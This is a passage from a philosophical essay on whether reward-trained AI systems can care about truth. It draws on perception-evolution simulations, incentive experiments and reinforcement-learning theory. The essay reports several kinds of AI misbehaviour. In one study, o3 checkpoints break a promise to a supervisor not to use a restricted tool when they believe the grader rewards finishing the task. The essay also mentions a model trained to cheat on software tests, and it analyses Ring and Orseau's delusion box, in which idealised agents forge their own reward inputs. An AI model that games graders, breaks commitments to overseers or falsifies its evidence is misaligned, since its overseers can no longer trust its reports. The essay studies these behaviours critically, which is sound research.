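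*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, presents the mathematical case for the theory. They compare two strategies for choosing between options that an animal can perceive only imperfectly. One example has three possible states of the world, which they suggest thinking of as foods, and two sensory signals, which we can take to be smells.

| Food | Share of all food | Chance of smell A | Chance of smell B | Benefit of eating it |
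|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| Second | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Third | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

An animal has to choose between something with smell A and something with smell B. If it uses the "Truth" strategy, it works out the most likely food behind each smell and compares the benefits of those two foods. Smell A most likely comes from the second food, with a probability of 9/13, and smell B from the third, with a probability of 9/15. The second food has a benefit of 4 and the third has a benefit of 3, so the animal picks smell A.

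An animal using the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the benefits over all three foods. Smell A comes from the three foods with probabilities 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13, so its average benefit is (20 + 36 + 9)/13, or 5. Smell B comes from them with probabilities 3/15, 3/15 and 9/15, so its average benefit is (60 + 12 + 27)/15, or 6.6. The animal picks smell B and does better, because smell B more often comes from the rare food that is worth 20.

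The theorem generalises this result. If an animal can have n distinct perceptions, then across all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, the chance that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), or about 78% for 10 perceptions and 98% for 100. Fitness-only by definition picks the option with the highest expected payoff, so on average it never does worse than Truth, and it does better whenever the two strategies pick different options. The proof estimates how often this happens by treating every pairing of their choices as equally likely. In nature, similar amounts of water or salt usually have similar effects, which should make the two strategies pick the same option more often than the proof assumes.

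*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the result circular, since evolution favours whatever improves fitness. That is fair about which strategy wins, because by definition no strategy can beat one that maximises expected fitness. But the theorem still counts against the assumption that perception closer to the truth is always more useful, which Prakash and colleagues show is common in textbooks.

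The larger problem is that the name "Truth" is misleading. Both strategies start from the same correct probabilities about which food is which, but the Truth strategy discards everything except its best guess, while Fitness-only keeps them all. If the hare used the Truth strategy when the probability of a fox was 2%, it would conclude that there was no fox and stay put. The accurate hare, which judges the probability correctly and runs at a low threshold, is using Fitness-only. The theorem therefore shows that a full and accurate set of probabilities beats a single best guess, which is no reason to think that natural selection favours falsehood.

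Prakash and colleagues reply that they described both strategies as estimating the state of the world only so that the two could compete on equal terms, and that the result supports their view that perception doesn't estimate the state of the world at all. But the winning strategy in their theorem relies on correct probabilities about the world, so the theorem cannot show that an animal would do well without them.

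### What many goals do to perception

Hoffman and his colleagues also ran simulations of evolution, in which accurate perception died out. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues noticed that the simulated creatures only ever had one thing to do (*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, 2022).

They give the example of a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. Very fresh and very salty pools are equally bad for its eggs, so the frog loses nothing if they look the same. But if it also eats fly larvae, and the best larvae live in fresh water, it will go hungry if it can't tell fresh pools from salty ones. The frog could use eyes that showed how salty a pool was both to lay eggs and to find food, which it couldn't do if they showed only how good the pool was for eggs.

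The frog could avoid this if pools looked different depending on whether it wanted to eat or to lay eggs. Berke and colleagues argue that human perception mostly doesn't work this way. For instance, two equal lines in a well-known illusion still look unequal to people who have just measured them. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that their claim about perception is controversial, and their conclusion depends on it.

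In their simulation, a resource comes in 11 amounts, and each agent sees every amount as either red or green. An agent counts as perceiving accurately if all its reds lie on one side of all its greens, so that colour tells it whether there is more or less of the resource. In each round, a payoff function sets what each amount is worth for the current task. The agent knows this function and chooses from several amounts by picking the colour that is worth more on average. After 100 rounds, agents reproduce in proportion to their total payoff, with occasional mutations.

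For each number of payoff functions, the researchers ran 1,000 simulations, each with 1,000 agents over 1,500 generations. About 99% of the starting agents perceived inaccurately. With one payoff function, an accurate strategy became the most common in 8% of simulations, which roughly matches Hoffman's result. That share rose to 12% with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

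Accurate strategies could win without thousands of tasks if the tasks were different enough. In a second set of simulations with only two payoff functions, accurate strategies won about 10% of the time when the functions were almost identical, 91% of the time when they overlapped by about half, and every time when they overlapped by only about a tenth.

"Accurate" means little here, since an agent that divides 11 amounts into "less" and "more" knows very little about them. *Between Interface and Truth*, a recent preprint by Dalla Riva, gives mathematical proofs that specify more exactly what kind of accuracy to expect. Dalla Riva measures how much it matters to tell two states of the world apart by taking the difference between their payoffs on each task, squaring it, and averaging over all the tasks the animal faces. If very fresh and very salty pools are equally bad for eggs but differ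 by 10 for feeding, and the frog spends half its time on each task, the average is (0 + 100)/2, or 50. Because this is above zero, a frog that sees the two pools as the same loses some payoff. If the average were zero, confusing them would never reduce the frog's payoff.

Dalla Riva calls the result ecological veridicality, which means preserving exactly the distinctions that an animal's tasks require, as far as its capacity allows. This fits both sides' simulations, because an animal with one task needs only the distinctions that matter for that task, and an animal with more tasks needs more of them. Some critics of Hoffman make a stronger claim. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) concludes that animals need accurate internal models of the space around them, so that in this case "fitness needs truth". But a model of space serves many tasks at once, so Dalla Riva's account could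 also explain why animals need an accurate one.

These results give qualified support to the premise that harm from error pushes a creature towards truth. A creature that uses the same perceptions for many purposes tends to perceive accurately whatever those purposes depend on. The pressure doesn't extend to truths without practical consequences, such as many facts about prime numbers.

Harm itself also does surprisingly little in the simulations. Nothing injures the agents of Berke and colleagues, which differ only in how many offspring they leave. Because each agent's expected share of the next generation is its payoff divided by everyone's total, multiplying every payoff by 100 would change nothing. Accuracy came from the variety of the tasks, and higher stakes would not have produced any more of it. (In the experiment with the homeostatic network, too, vulnerability helped only when the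 task kept changing.)

### Paying people a month's income to be right

Evolution works over generations, but someone who thinks stakes matter might say that people respond to them at once by thinking harder. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 college students in Nairobi, using four well-known reasoning errors that arise in problems with objectively correct answers.

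One of these errors is neglecting base rates. In a typical problem, 1% of the women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. Students had to say how likely it is that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 will have cancer and test positive, and about 95 will test positive without having it, so the answer is 8 out of 103, or about 7.8%. Most people's estimates are much too high. The other tasks tested whether an arbitrary number influenced students' estimates, whether they picked the cards that could disprove a rule, and whether they resisted a tempting first answer.

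Each student first worked on one kind of problem for no money. The researchers then gave the student a different kind and offered a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130), choosing the amount at random. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

The small bonus made almost no difference to how long students spent on the problems. The large bonus made them spend about 40% longer but hardly improved their answers. In five of the six tasks, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in errors between the small and large bonuses. Depending on the task, they could rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points. Only problems with a tempting first answer showed a clear gain, of about 0.2 standard deviations. Even with a month's income at stake, students got 40% to 90% of answers wrong, depending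 on the task.

The researchers had also asked 68 experimental economists and Harvard students to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

Enke and colleagues suggest that money stops people from settling for their first thought but can't teach them a method they don't know. A student who doesn't know how to combine the two rates in the cancer problem won't figure it out by looking at the numbers for another minute.

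The experiment is a limited test of harm. Students who failed lost only the chance of a bonus, and they didn't get repeated attempts with feedback. People who lost something with each mistake and got feedback every time might improve a great deal, but we would then need to know how much of the improvement came from the losses and how much from the feedback alone.

### Answering to an audience

People also face social stakes, as when they have to defend a judgment to someone else. In a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock examined many experiments in which, typically, some participants expect to justify their answers and others expect to remain anonymous. Their main conclusion was that the effect depends on the kind of accountability. They compared the findings in prose and did not calculate one overall effect, which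 would have hidden these differences.

Studies of accountability have found that people think more carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It helps if the audience wants accuracy and will ask how people reached their judgment, not just how things turned out. If people know what the audience thinks, they tend to move towards its opinion. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for ways to defend what they said. Extra effort can also make judgments worse, for example when people who want to seem thorough give weight to irrelevant details.

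People can avoid sanction without being right, which is a problem for the idea that vulnerability to sanction leads them to care about truth. An employee who fears her manager can avoid blame by being right or by agreeing with him, and agreeing is often easier.

Experiments with political news show the same choice more directly. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, asked 3,364 Americans across four experiments to judge whether true and false headlines were accurate. Paying participants for correct answers made them more accurate and reduced partisan bias by about 30%. Most of the change came from participants becoming more willing to accept true headlines that suited the other party (a moderate effect of 0.47 standard deviations). When the researchers instead paid people to identify headlines their political allies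 would like, accuracy fell.

Paying people for accuracy therefore made them more accurate, while paying them for something else made them less accurate. As with the quiz program that learned to say "Sydney", whether accuracy rises or falls depends on whoever sets the rewards.

Small payments improved performance much more in Rathje and colleagues' study than large ones did in Enke and colleagues', probably because the tasks were difficult for different reasons. Many of Rathje's participants seem to have been able to recognise a true headline about the other party already, but didn't do so, or didn't say so, until they had a reason. The payment couldn't have taught them anything about the news. Asking participants to be accurate also improved their judgments without payment, so some needed only a reminder, even with nothing at stake.

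### Right answers and the reasons for them

Suppose two of the students in Nairobi put the same effort into the cancer problem, solve it, and earn the large bonus. One takes her money and leaves. The other stays to ask whether 7.8% was really the answer, because it still seems too low to her, even though the reply can't change what she earns. If only the second student cares about the answer for its own sake, we couldn't tell from their scores or the time they took.

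The bonus makes the difference harder to see, because it gives both students the same reason to try. An observer may even mistake which student cares more, since one who cares deeply about the answer but doesn't know the method will do worse than one who wants only the money but has taken a statistics course. An experimenter would learn more about what the students want by running a version of Turner's test, such as paying for a wrong answer and seeing who refuses the money.

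Stakes may still lead someone to care about truth. A person may learn statistics for the money and come to love it. Evolution may have produced something similar. Berke and colleagues point out that people can adapt to goals their ancestors never had. An animal that can't predict which facts it will need may benefit from exploring its surroundings before it has a use for what it learns. Natural selection could then favour curiosity that the animal satisfies for its own sake, even though the trait spread because it helped the animal's ancestors survive.

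This may be the best case for the claim that caring about truth began with danger, but the simulations alone don't establish it. Their agents became accurate without wanting to know anything, so an account of how curiosity evolved has to explain where that desire came from. Such an account would also make danger less important than the claim requires, because curiosity would be useful in many ways that are hard to predict, and it would help with finding food as surely as with escaping foxes.

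## What reward does in a trained system, and whether it can amount to caring

Curiosity may have spread because it helped animals survive, but a child who turns over a stone to see what lives there isn't doing it to survive or reproduce. The argument from reward assumes that machines are different, and that if reward produced a system's habit of getting things right, the system must value getting things right only for the reward. Whether this is right depends on what a reward changes in a learner and when it arrives.

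### A score that arrives afterwards

Suppose developers are training a language model to answer history questions, and one of the questions is when a certain bridge opened. The model writes eight answers, and a grader scores each one. As in the quiz program, answers that score above the average then become more likely and the others less likely, but here this happens through changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes.

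The model receives a reward only after its answers are finished. As the philosopher Patrick Butlin points out in his slides *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the reward does not affect how the model processed the input that led to it. The model need not even receive the score as an input. Training uses the score to change the model slightly, as if a surgeon altered a student's brain each night according to marks that nobody shows her.

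A released model usually has fixed parameters and receives no reward. If it tells a student that a bridge opened in 1932 when it opened in 1934, the mistake changes nothing in the model. If she objects, the next reply may be right, because her objection is now part of the text the model is continuing. But another student who asks in a new conversation may get 1932 again. Developers may later train a new version on such conversations, but the released model stays the same.

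This matters for premise 3, that errors cannot harm a reward-trained system. If harm means mere correction, the premise is false only during training and is close to true of a released model. But even if a released model's mistakes don't change it, it doesn't follow that the model can't care about truth, because people with severe amnesia can care without lasting correction. A man who can't form new memories plainly cares whether his daughter's train has arrived if he asks about it, worries when he hears that it is late, and asks again ten minutes later because he has forgotten the answer.

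### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

Turner used a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in bins to illustrate his view that reward strengthens whatever processing led to it. A common reply is that training selects systems for high reward, so it must select systems that want reward. Turner answers with a case in which an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, which is also the only red object around. Every agent that scores well reaches both the goal and a red object. Selecting for high reward therefore selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, and we can't tell from the scores whether an agent wants reward, the goal or red objects.

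Selecting for something doesn't always produce creatures that aim at it. Turner's best example is evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who want sweet food, company and the answers to riddles. Some of them took vows of celibacy and spent their lives copying manuscripts.

The same could be true of a model that gets points for true answers. The points might explain why the model is disposed to find things out, even though they are not what it is trying to get. Premise 4, that a reward-trained system ultimately aims only at reward, would then be false of this model. But the comparison with evolution shows only that this is possible, and training could equally have produced a wish to sound right.

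A system may also come to value as an end something its trainer rewarded only as a means. Marklund and colleagues point out that reward functions often combine what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, a grader might give points for citing sources because citations usually go with accuracy, and a system might come to treat citations as an end. Marklund and colleagues see this as a cause of misaligned systems, but it could sometimes lead a model to value accuracy for its own sake, even if the company training it rewards accurate answers only because they sell subscriptions.

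The comparison with evolution has a weakness, however. For most of history no creature had any idea of reproductive fitness, so none could aim at it, but a language model learns about reward and graders from text before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since acknowledged that he did not appreciate this in 2022. If a model's reasoning already includes steps such as "the grader will probably check the date", a good score can strengthen those steps along with the rest of the reasoning.

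The methods Turner had in mind adjust behaviour directly, as the quiz program's rule does. Other methods have the system predict reward. One is Q-learning, which Butlin explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) using a program that learned to play Atari games. The program estimates how much reward will follow from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

A hypothetical Q-learning system can look up a date before it answers. It gets 1 point for a right answer and nothing for looking up the date. All its estimates start at 0, each update moves an estimate halfway to its new target, and a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value.

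- On the first try, the system happens to look up the date and answers correctly. Its estimate for answering after a look-up rises to 0.5. Its estimate for looking up stays at 0, because at that point it did not expect any reward to follow.
- On the second try, looking up leads to a situation that the system now values at 0.5. The target for looking up is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so that estimate rises to 0.225.

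If the answers stay correct, the estimates approach 1 for answering and 0.9 for looking up. This system checks its facts because it predicts that reward will follow, so it is fair to call checking a means to reward.

The case is clearer still for R-Max, a planning algorithm that Butlin also describes. It learns tables of what each action leads to and how much reward each situation brings. It then calculates the results of every action sequence of a fixed length and takes the first step of the most rewarding one. Premise 4 is true of R-Max by construction. Such a planner would choose a false answer over a true one whenever the false answer scored higher. It might also falsify its own evidence to raise its score, which the next section examines.

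Premise 4 is therefore true of some learners, such as R-Max, but not of others, such as the quiz program. Language models could resemble either, depending on what their training has produced.

These differences are not superficial, even if the reward hypothesis is true. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists this hypothesis among the field's dogmas and states it as the claim that all goals "can be well thought of" as maximising a reward signal. That is a claim about how to describe goals. For example, we could describe the scientist who published the result that refuted her theory as maximising a score that rises by one whenever she learns something. She has never heard of this score and doesn't want it, and describing her this way is another way of saying that she wants to know things.

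### Evidence that models come to pursue reward

Pursuing reward has an advantage over most other goals that training might produce because it works on every task. Sounding like an expert may score well on essays but won't make a computer program run, whereas finding out what the grader rewards helps with both. Redwood Research's January 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no extra reasoning about means.

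There is now some experimental evidence. As the first section described, Højmark and colleagues train two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about what a grader rewards. In one test from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it can't finish its task without the tool. One copy had learned from invented documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other had learned the reverse.

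The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training. In a late version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke it 9% of the time. In an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

The models' programming style changed in a similar way. When the grader's supposed preference on, say, quotation marks conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership, later versions tended to follow the grader's more than earlier ones did. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and an invented European law, so a general tendency to obey authorities would not explain the difference. In a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat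 on software tests, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

These versions of o3 came from a capability-focused training run with no safety training, so they may differ from the models people use. As a side effect of training on the invented documents, both copies of the early version broke the promise less often than the model had before that training, perhaps because honesty came up so often in them. Højmark and colleagues don't regard reward-seeking as a fixed trait, since a model might reason about graders when it writes software but not when it chats.

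For the late version of o3, keeping a promise looks largely like a means to reward, and the argument from reward predicts the same about truth. But the test was about honesty, and a system can be dishonest and still want to know what is true, like the historian who lies to a rival about an archive. A strong response to a grader also doesn't establish premise 4, that a reward-trained system aims at *nothing but* reward. A civil servant may rewrite a memo when she learns what the minister likes and still care whether the figures in it are right.

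### Desire, agency and the possibility of error

Rejecting premise 4 doesn't show that any trained system cares about truth. For a system to care, training would have to produce something like a desire, and some philosophers' theories allow for this.

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) bases an account of desire on the neuroscience of reward. On his theory, to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, meaning that representing it as having happened helps produce the signal that drives the creature's learning. For instance, a girl wants her team to win if seeing it win contributes to her brain's learning signal. Schroeder considers pleasure and the urge to act to be normal effects of a desire rather than the desire itself.

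If Schroeder is right, whatever works as a reward for a creature is what it wants as an end. A system whose learning signal came from discovering that it was right would then want to be right as an end, which is the opposite of what the argument from reward concludes.

The theory fits current training less well than this suggests, because the system that learns is often not the one that judges the answers. The marker decides whether the quiz program's reply is right, and the program receives only a number. A separate reward model may score a language model's answers, and the language model doesn't have to represent them as right or wrong. A system that judged its own answers and learned from those judgments would fit the theory better.

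One objection to Schroeder's theory is that we normally recognise a desire by what someone pursues, not by what she learns from. Suppose a drug blocks a woman's learning signal for an afternoon while she searches the woods for her lost dog. Few people would say that she has stopped wanting to find the dog. Schroeder could reply that the drug only interrupts a system that is still in place. But a released language model with fixed parameters may have no such system. If so, his theory implies that it has no desires, however persistently it pursues something.

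Butlin's account of agency avoids this result. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that actions are behaviour controlled by thought, and that learning has to establish this control. For example, a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. If the bird finds the pellets tasty, it learns to peck when its visual system is in that state, partly because the state correlates with red pellets.

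Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too broad. AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels pictures, learned to produce the label "panda" from internal patterns that correlate with pandas, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to an output's later effects. The system that learned to look up dates meets this condition because it learned to take a step that led to reward only later, but the quiz program doesn't, because its reply has no effect on which question comes next.

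By this standard, a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent. A model that has also learned by reinforcement to carry out long tasks, where each step changes the situation it faces next, seems to be one. It would remain an agent after its developers fixed its parameters, because its behaviour would still result from the right kind of learning. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) makes the stronger claim that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons.

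Butlin's account makes agency depend on a system's history, which many people will find hard to accept. Suppose engineers trained a second program to copy the date-checking system's choices from a list of examples. It would behave the same way, but Butlin says it would not be an agent. He says the same about an exact replica of a person that forms by chance in a swamp, at least at first. If the replica starts looking for a way out of the swamp, it already seems to have a goal.

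Butlin's account also does little to show that a system can care about truth. He says that contributing to reward is what makes a reinforcement learning system's outputs correct, which sounds like premise 4. But this standard comes from how the system learned, and it may not match what the system now pursues, just as the celibate copyist isn't trying to leave descendants. Butlin is also describing agency in a minimal sense that includes a program playing Atari games.

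Another possibility is that training gives a system a standard by which it can be wrong. Dennett's example is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. If it accepts a metal disc of the same size and weight, it has made a mistake. Suppose its owner then moves it to Panama to accept a local coin that it can't tell from a quarter. Accepting an American quarter is now a mistake because the machine's job has changed, even though nothing inside it has.

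Training could assign such a job without anyone choosing it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, discuss how a model matches verbs to their subjects. If training preserved an internal state because it tracked whether the subject was singular or plural, tracking this is the state's function. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the state also indicates a plural subject. If researchers change the state to indicate a singular subject and the model then writes the right verb, they have evidence that the state had misrepresented the subject. The model would have been wrong by a standard that came from its training, whether or not the error harmed it.

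It is harder to say whether any state in a language model has the function of tracking facts about the world. Millière and Buckner acknowledge that training a model to predict the next word doesn't seem likely to create such a function. They report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that later training on human preferences can. But if the people comparing answers preferred those that sounded right, that training may have selected states for tracking what sounds right, and such states would succeed at their function even when a convincing answer was false.

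Even a clear standard of error would not be enough for caring. A heart that beats irregularly is failing at its function, but the failure doesn't matter to the heart. A machine's answer can likewise be wrong by the standard of the function it was trained to perform, but premise 1 requires the error to matter to the machine.

### Whether a low reward is a harm

If a low score harmed the system that received it, errors could harm reward-trained systems, and premise 3 would be false. The choice of numbers is partly arbitrary, though training methods often use negative scores, which look like punishments. Suppose the marker gives the quiz program 101 points for "Canberra" and 100 for "Sydney", instead of 1 and 0. The average also rises by 100, so the program makes exactly the same adjustments as before. It learns to avoid the wrong answer just as quickly, even though that answer now gets 100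 points.

Partly for this reason, *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) defines an agent's happiness as reward relative to expectation, or r + γV(new) − V(old). Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and V(old) is its earlier estimate of all the reward to come, including r. V(new) is its estimate, after seeing the result, of the reward still to come. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

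In one example, an agent can stay where it is and get nothing, or move to a second place. It loses 1 point for moving, but then gets 2 points for every step it spends there. The discount factor is 0.5.

Suppose the agent expects no reward from either place but moves anyway. Its happiness during the move is −1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = −1, so it is unhappy. On the next step its happiness is 2 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 2. Once it has learned the true values, which are 1 for the first place and 4 for the second, its happiness during the same move is −1 + 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 0. On each later step it is 2 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = 0, so the agent is neither happy nor unhappy, even though it still gets 2 points a step.

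Daswani and Leike prove that, under their definition of happiness, an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero. They compare this to the way people tend to eventually return to their usual mood after a lottery win or a serious accident. They also tested the definition on data from a gambling game in which 18,420 people reported how happy they felt. Its correlation with the reports was 0.56, about the same as that of the sum of the rewards (0.59), and they call the result inconclusive.

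On its second try, the quiz program scored 0 when the average was 0.5, which gives a happiness of −0.5. The program uses the same number to correct itself. If this kind of unhappiness is a harm, then every below-average score that corrects such a learner also harms it.

But this measure depends on how a score compares with the expected score, not on whether the answer is wrong. A system that always answers wrongly and expects to score 0 is never unhappy, but a system that gives an excellent answer is unhappy if it expects 0.9 and scores 0.8. So even if this kind of unhappiness were a harm, it would come from scoring lower than expected, not from being wrong.

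A more basic reply is that a number harms nobody unless someone feels it or has interests that it affects. A rain gauge could subtract the forecast from the actual rainfall every day without becoming unhappy in a drought. Daswani and Leike set aside the problem of consciousness, but say that solving it might tell us which agents' happiness we should care about. In the training described at the start of this section, the training program calculates the expectation outside the language model, by averaging the eight scores.

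Some recent experiments suggest that reward can be connected to more than subtracting one number from another. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained language models to move through mazes made of emoji. Stepping on one emoji earned 20 points, stepping on another lost 10, and stepping on a third, which marked the ordinary path, lost a tenth of a point. The researchers had picked emoji with no obvious good or bad associations. After training, they identified one pattern of internal activity associated with stepping on the penalized emoji and another associated with stepping on the rewarded one.

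They then added these patterns to the activity of models that had never seen the maze, while the models did unrelated tasks. The pattern for the penalised emoji made the models more negative about themselves, less confident about facts, and more likely to refuse borderline requests and to backtrack needlessly in mathematics. The pattern for the rewarded emoji had the opposite effects. The penalised emoji's pattern also resembled the models' patterns for emotions such as shame and humiliation, while the rewarded emoji's resembled those for pride and fulfilment.

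Han and colleagues conclude that language models already represent how well things are going for them relative to their goals, and that training on reward uses this representation. They call it functional welfare and don't claim that the models experience anything. Most of the effects also appeared when the researchers trained the models on examples of good routes instead of rewards, so these effects don't require training on reward.

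According to *AI Wellbeing*, a study of how language models express pleasure and pain, models also try to end what they treat as bad experiences when they can. The study doesn't assume that the models are conscious either. A model could have learned from human writing how people behave when things go badly, and could imitate that behaviour. That would explain much of this evidence without anything being bad for the model.

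A stronger objection is that nothing can be good or bad for a system that isn't alive, because only self-maintaining living things have interests. Butlin replies that animals have good and bad experiences connected with things other than their own survival, such as reproduction. He argues that a non-living system could replicate the internal processes behind these experiences, and that conscious experience depends on internal features. Jaeger would presumably deny that a machine could replicate these processes, since he thinks separating software from hardware rules out real needs.

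Butlin also thinks that good or bad experiences may not require ongoing reward training. One candidate he considers is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that evaluates possible future positions during a game, when the program receives no reward. A language model with fixed parameters might similarly represent its answer as going wrong while writing it. If getting something wrong is ever bad for such a model, the harm more likely lies in this kind of representation than in a score given after the answer is finished.

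### Arguments from what machines lack

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use the name "Games of Lacks" for arguments that language models can't think because they supposedly lack something people have, such as bodies, feelings or something at stake. Cappelen and Dever reply either that the models do have it or that thought doesn't require it, and they often support the second reply by pointing out how much people differ from one another. One can reply to the argument from vulnerability in a similar way, since a person born unable to feel pain can still care whether she has the right date for a battle.

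They also object to the claim that a language model is "just" something simpler, such as a word predictor. Millière and Buckner similarly describe a "redescription fallacy", which is inferring from a model's initial training, which rewarded good predictions, that predicting words is all it can do. Saying that a system "only maximises reward" can be the same mistake, since it treats the process that shaped the system as a full description of what the system does.

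But some missing features do rule out caring about truth. A stone can't care about truth, because it can't represent anything as true. A critic may argue from a missing feature as long as she has an independent reason to think that caring requires it.

Cappelen and Dever's case for machine minds gives less support to the claim that language models care about truth than to the claim that they know things. They start from what language models appear to do, such as answering questions, and argue that answering implies knowledge, which implies belief, and so on to desires and intentions. But a model that wants to be right and a model that wants a good mark will give the same answers as long as the marker is right. Cappelen and Dever also leave consciousness out of their argument, so they don't answer critics who think that only a being with feelings can lose anything.

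Developers' intentions don't settle whether a trained system cares about truth. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution describing the character it wants its Claude models to have. In the passage on truth-seeking, the company says it wants Claude to care about seeing and understanding the truth. This is a stronger aim than accuracy or honesty, but it is still only an aim, and Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that training may not work as intended.

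A developer who wants a model to care about the truth might give high scores to answers that show concern for it. Those scores may instead strengthen the model's skill at guessing what the grader likes. To tell the concern from the skill, the developer would need a case where they lead to different answers, such as one where the model has good reason to believe that the grader prefers a comforting falsehood.

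## What ideal agents do when they can falsify their own evidence

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes an extreme hypothetical case in which wanting truth and wanting reward lead to different behaviour. A very capable agent can rewrite its observations before it receives them, so if it wants to see a high score, it can show itself one.

Their agent is a variant of AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives simpler programs a higher initial probability. It drops the programs that conflict with what it observes, then picks the action with the highest average reward across the rest. No real machine can do this calculation, but theorists use it to study what a learner would do if nothing limited its intelligence.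 *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper limit on one formal measure of intelligence.

Saying that such an agent "wants" something means only that its formula for choosing actions gives that thing a high value. We can tell from the formula exactly what the agent aims at, which nobody can yet do for a language model. Whether anything matters to the agent remains an open question.

### The delusion box

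Normally, the agent acts and the environment sends back an observation. Ring and Orseau put a device called the delusion box between the two. One part of each action now affects the environment, and the other is a program that the box uses to convert the environment's observation into the one the agent receives. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. If the agent programs it to show a sunny beach, the agent sees one whatever the weather. The box stands for any way a capable system might tamper with its own inputs, such as rewiring the sensor that reports its score.

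Ring and Orseau compare four agents that learn and plan in the same way but maximise different things.

- The reward-seeker maximises the total reward it observes over a fixed number of future steps. Each reward is between 0 and 1.
- The goal-seeker gets 1 point, once only, when its observations meet a set condition. Each step of delay halves the value of that point.
- The prediction-seeker gets 1 point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
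- The knowledge-seeker tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some future time.

The reward-seeker's reward is part of its observation, so it can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Whether it does so depends on the probability P it assigns to the box existing. Let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it.

If the agent tries the box, it expects at least P per step, because it gets full reward if the box exists and, at worst, nothing if it doesn't. If it leaves the box alone, it expects r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, which averages to at most P × r + (1 − P). Trying the box is therefore better once P > P × r + (1 − P), which rearranges to P × (2 − r) > 1, or P > 1/(2 − r).

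For an agent that averages 0.5 without the box, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. For one that averages 0.9, it is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An agent that already does well needs to be surer of the box before it gives up its ordinary work, but any agent that averages less than 1 will switch once it is sure enough. It may switch below the threshold, since the calculation assumes the worst about the box and the best about ordinary work.

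Premise 5, that a system which aims only at reward values truth only as a means to reward, is true of this agent. It needs accurate beliefs to discover the box and learn to program it, but once the box reports 1 at every step, it has no further use for most facts about the world. Ring and Orseau compare this to drug use, with the difference that the agent can still reason and take in information, because it has to forge only the reward. This doesn't support premise 4, because Ring and Orseau stipulate that the agent aims at reward, and a real learner may not.

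The goal-seeker uses the box even more readily. Suppose its goal is to observe a message confirming that a certain proof is correct. A forged message satisfies this goal completely. Finding the proof and having someone check it would take ten steps, but the box can produce the message in three, so the box is worth at least P/8 and the real proof at most 1/1,024. The agent therefore uses the box once P is above 1/128, or about 0.8%.

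The prediction-seeker also has a reason to use the box, even though it scores by being right and so may seem to care more about truth. It can program the box to output only zeros, predict zero every time, and never make another mistake. Ring and Orseau argue that it will find this shortcut because a learner makes fewer errors in working out that it has a box than in learning everything about the world outside. Unlike the reward-seeker, it has to block real observations, because it might predict any of them wrongly.

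Similarly, a student who wanted only to answer correctly could ask for the same easy question every day. Such a student wants to be right, but doesn't want to find anything out. (Language models also start by learning to predict, but in that stage of training they don't choose the text they have to predict, so this shortcut is not open to them.)

### The knowledge-seeker

The knowledge-seeker needs no teacher or outside reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau describes its goal as exploring its world as well as possible. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will not keep using the delusion box.

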